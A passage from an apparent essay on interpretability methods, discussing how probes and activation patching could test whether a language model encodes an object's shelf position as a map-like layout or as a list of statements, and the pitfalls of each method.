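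A mixed view could predict a sharp code for objects and a graded code for places in the same vector. Klein's view, that the basic format is at most a list, would be hard to defend if moving the lamp automatically updated its relations in both dimensions in later layers. If the relations changed only when the model was asked about them, it might be calculating them from a list.

### What can go wrong with probes and patches

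A probe can recover the lamp's column from a map, a list of coordinates or a set of statements, so its success is weak evidence about format, and the model may not use the information the probe recovers. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form the probe can't decode.

Patching tests whether a model uses a representation, but it can push the model into a state that no input would produce. After the patch, the activation at the lamp's token may encode column 4 while a copy of the lamp's old position remains elsewhere. The model might then answer "3" to one question and "4" to another, much as if it stored separate statements, even if it normally uses a layout. The "one statement changes" pattern therefore supports the discursive view only if it persists when researchers also patch other places that might hold a copy.

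To check this, the researchers can write new sentences that put the lamp in column 4 and see whether, in later layers, the patched activations come to resemble the ones those sentences produce. They should also ask the model unrelated questions to see whether the patch has damaged it more generally. Wu, Yu and colleagues measured how fluent the text remained after some of their interventions, and they note that replacing activations is more invasive than adding to them.

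An edit can also succeed just by making one word more likely, which may have happened when Tehenan and colleagues added their direction for "above". In the shelf example, the same edit should produce "three" for one question, "two" for another and the name of an object for a third.

Finally, the researchers have to choose a definition of format before they look at the results. If the lamp moves smoothly along its shelf and nothing else about it is picture-like, its position is iconic by Greenberg's definition, which includes dials, but not by Quilty-Dunn's two marks. They also have to decide beforehand which tokens and layers count as parts of the representation. With five tokens in the key and 32 layers, there are 160 places to patch, and a few may look like a map by chance. Gröger and colleagues found the same problem when comparing models, where choosing the best-matching pair of layers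 makes even unrelated representations look similar.
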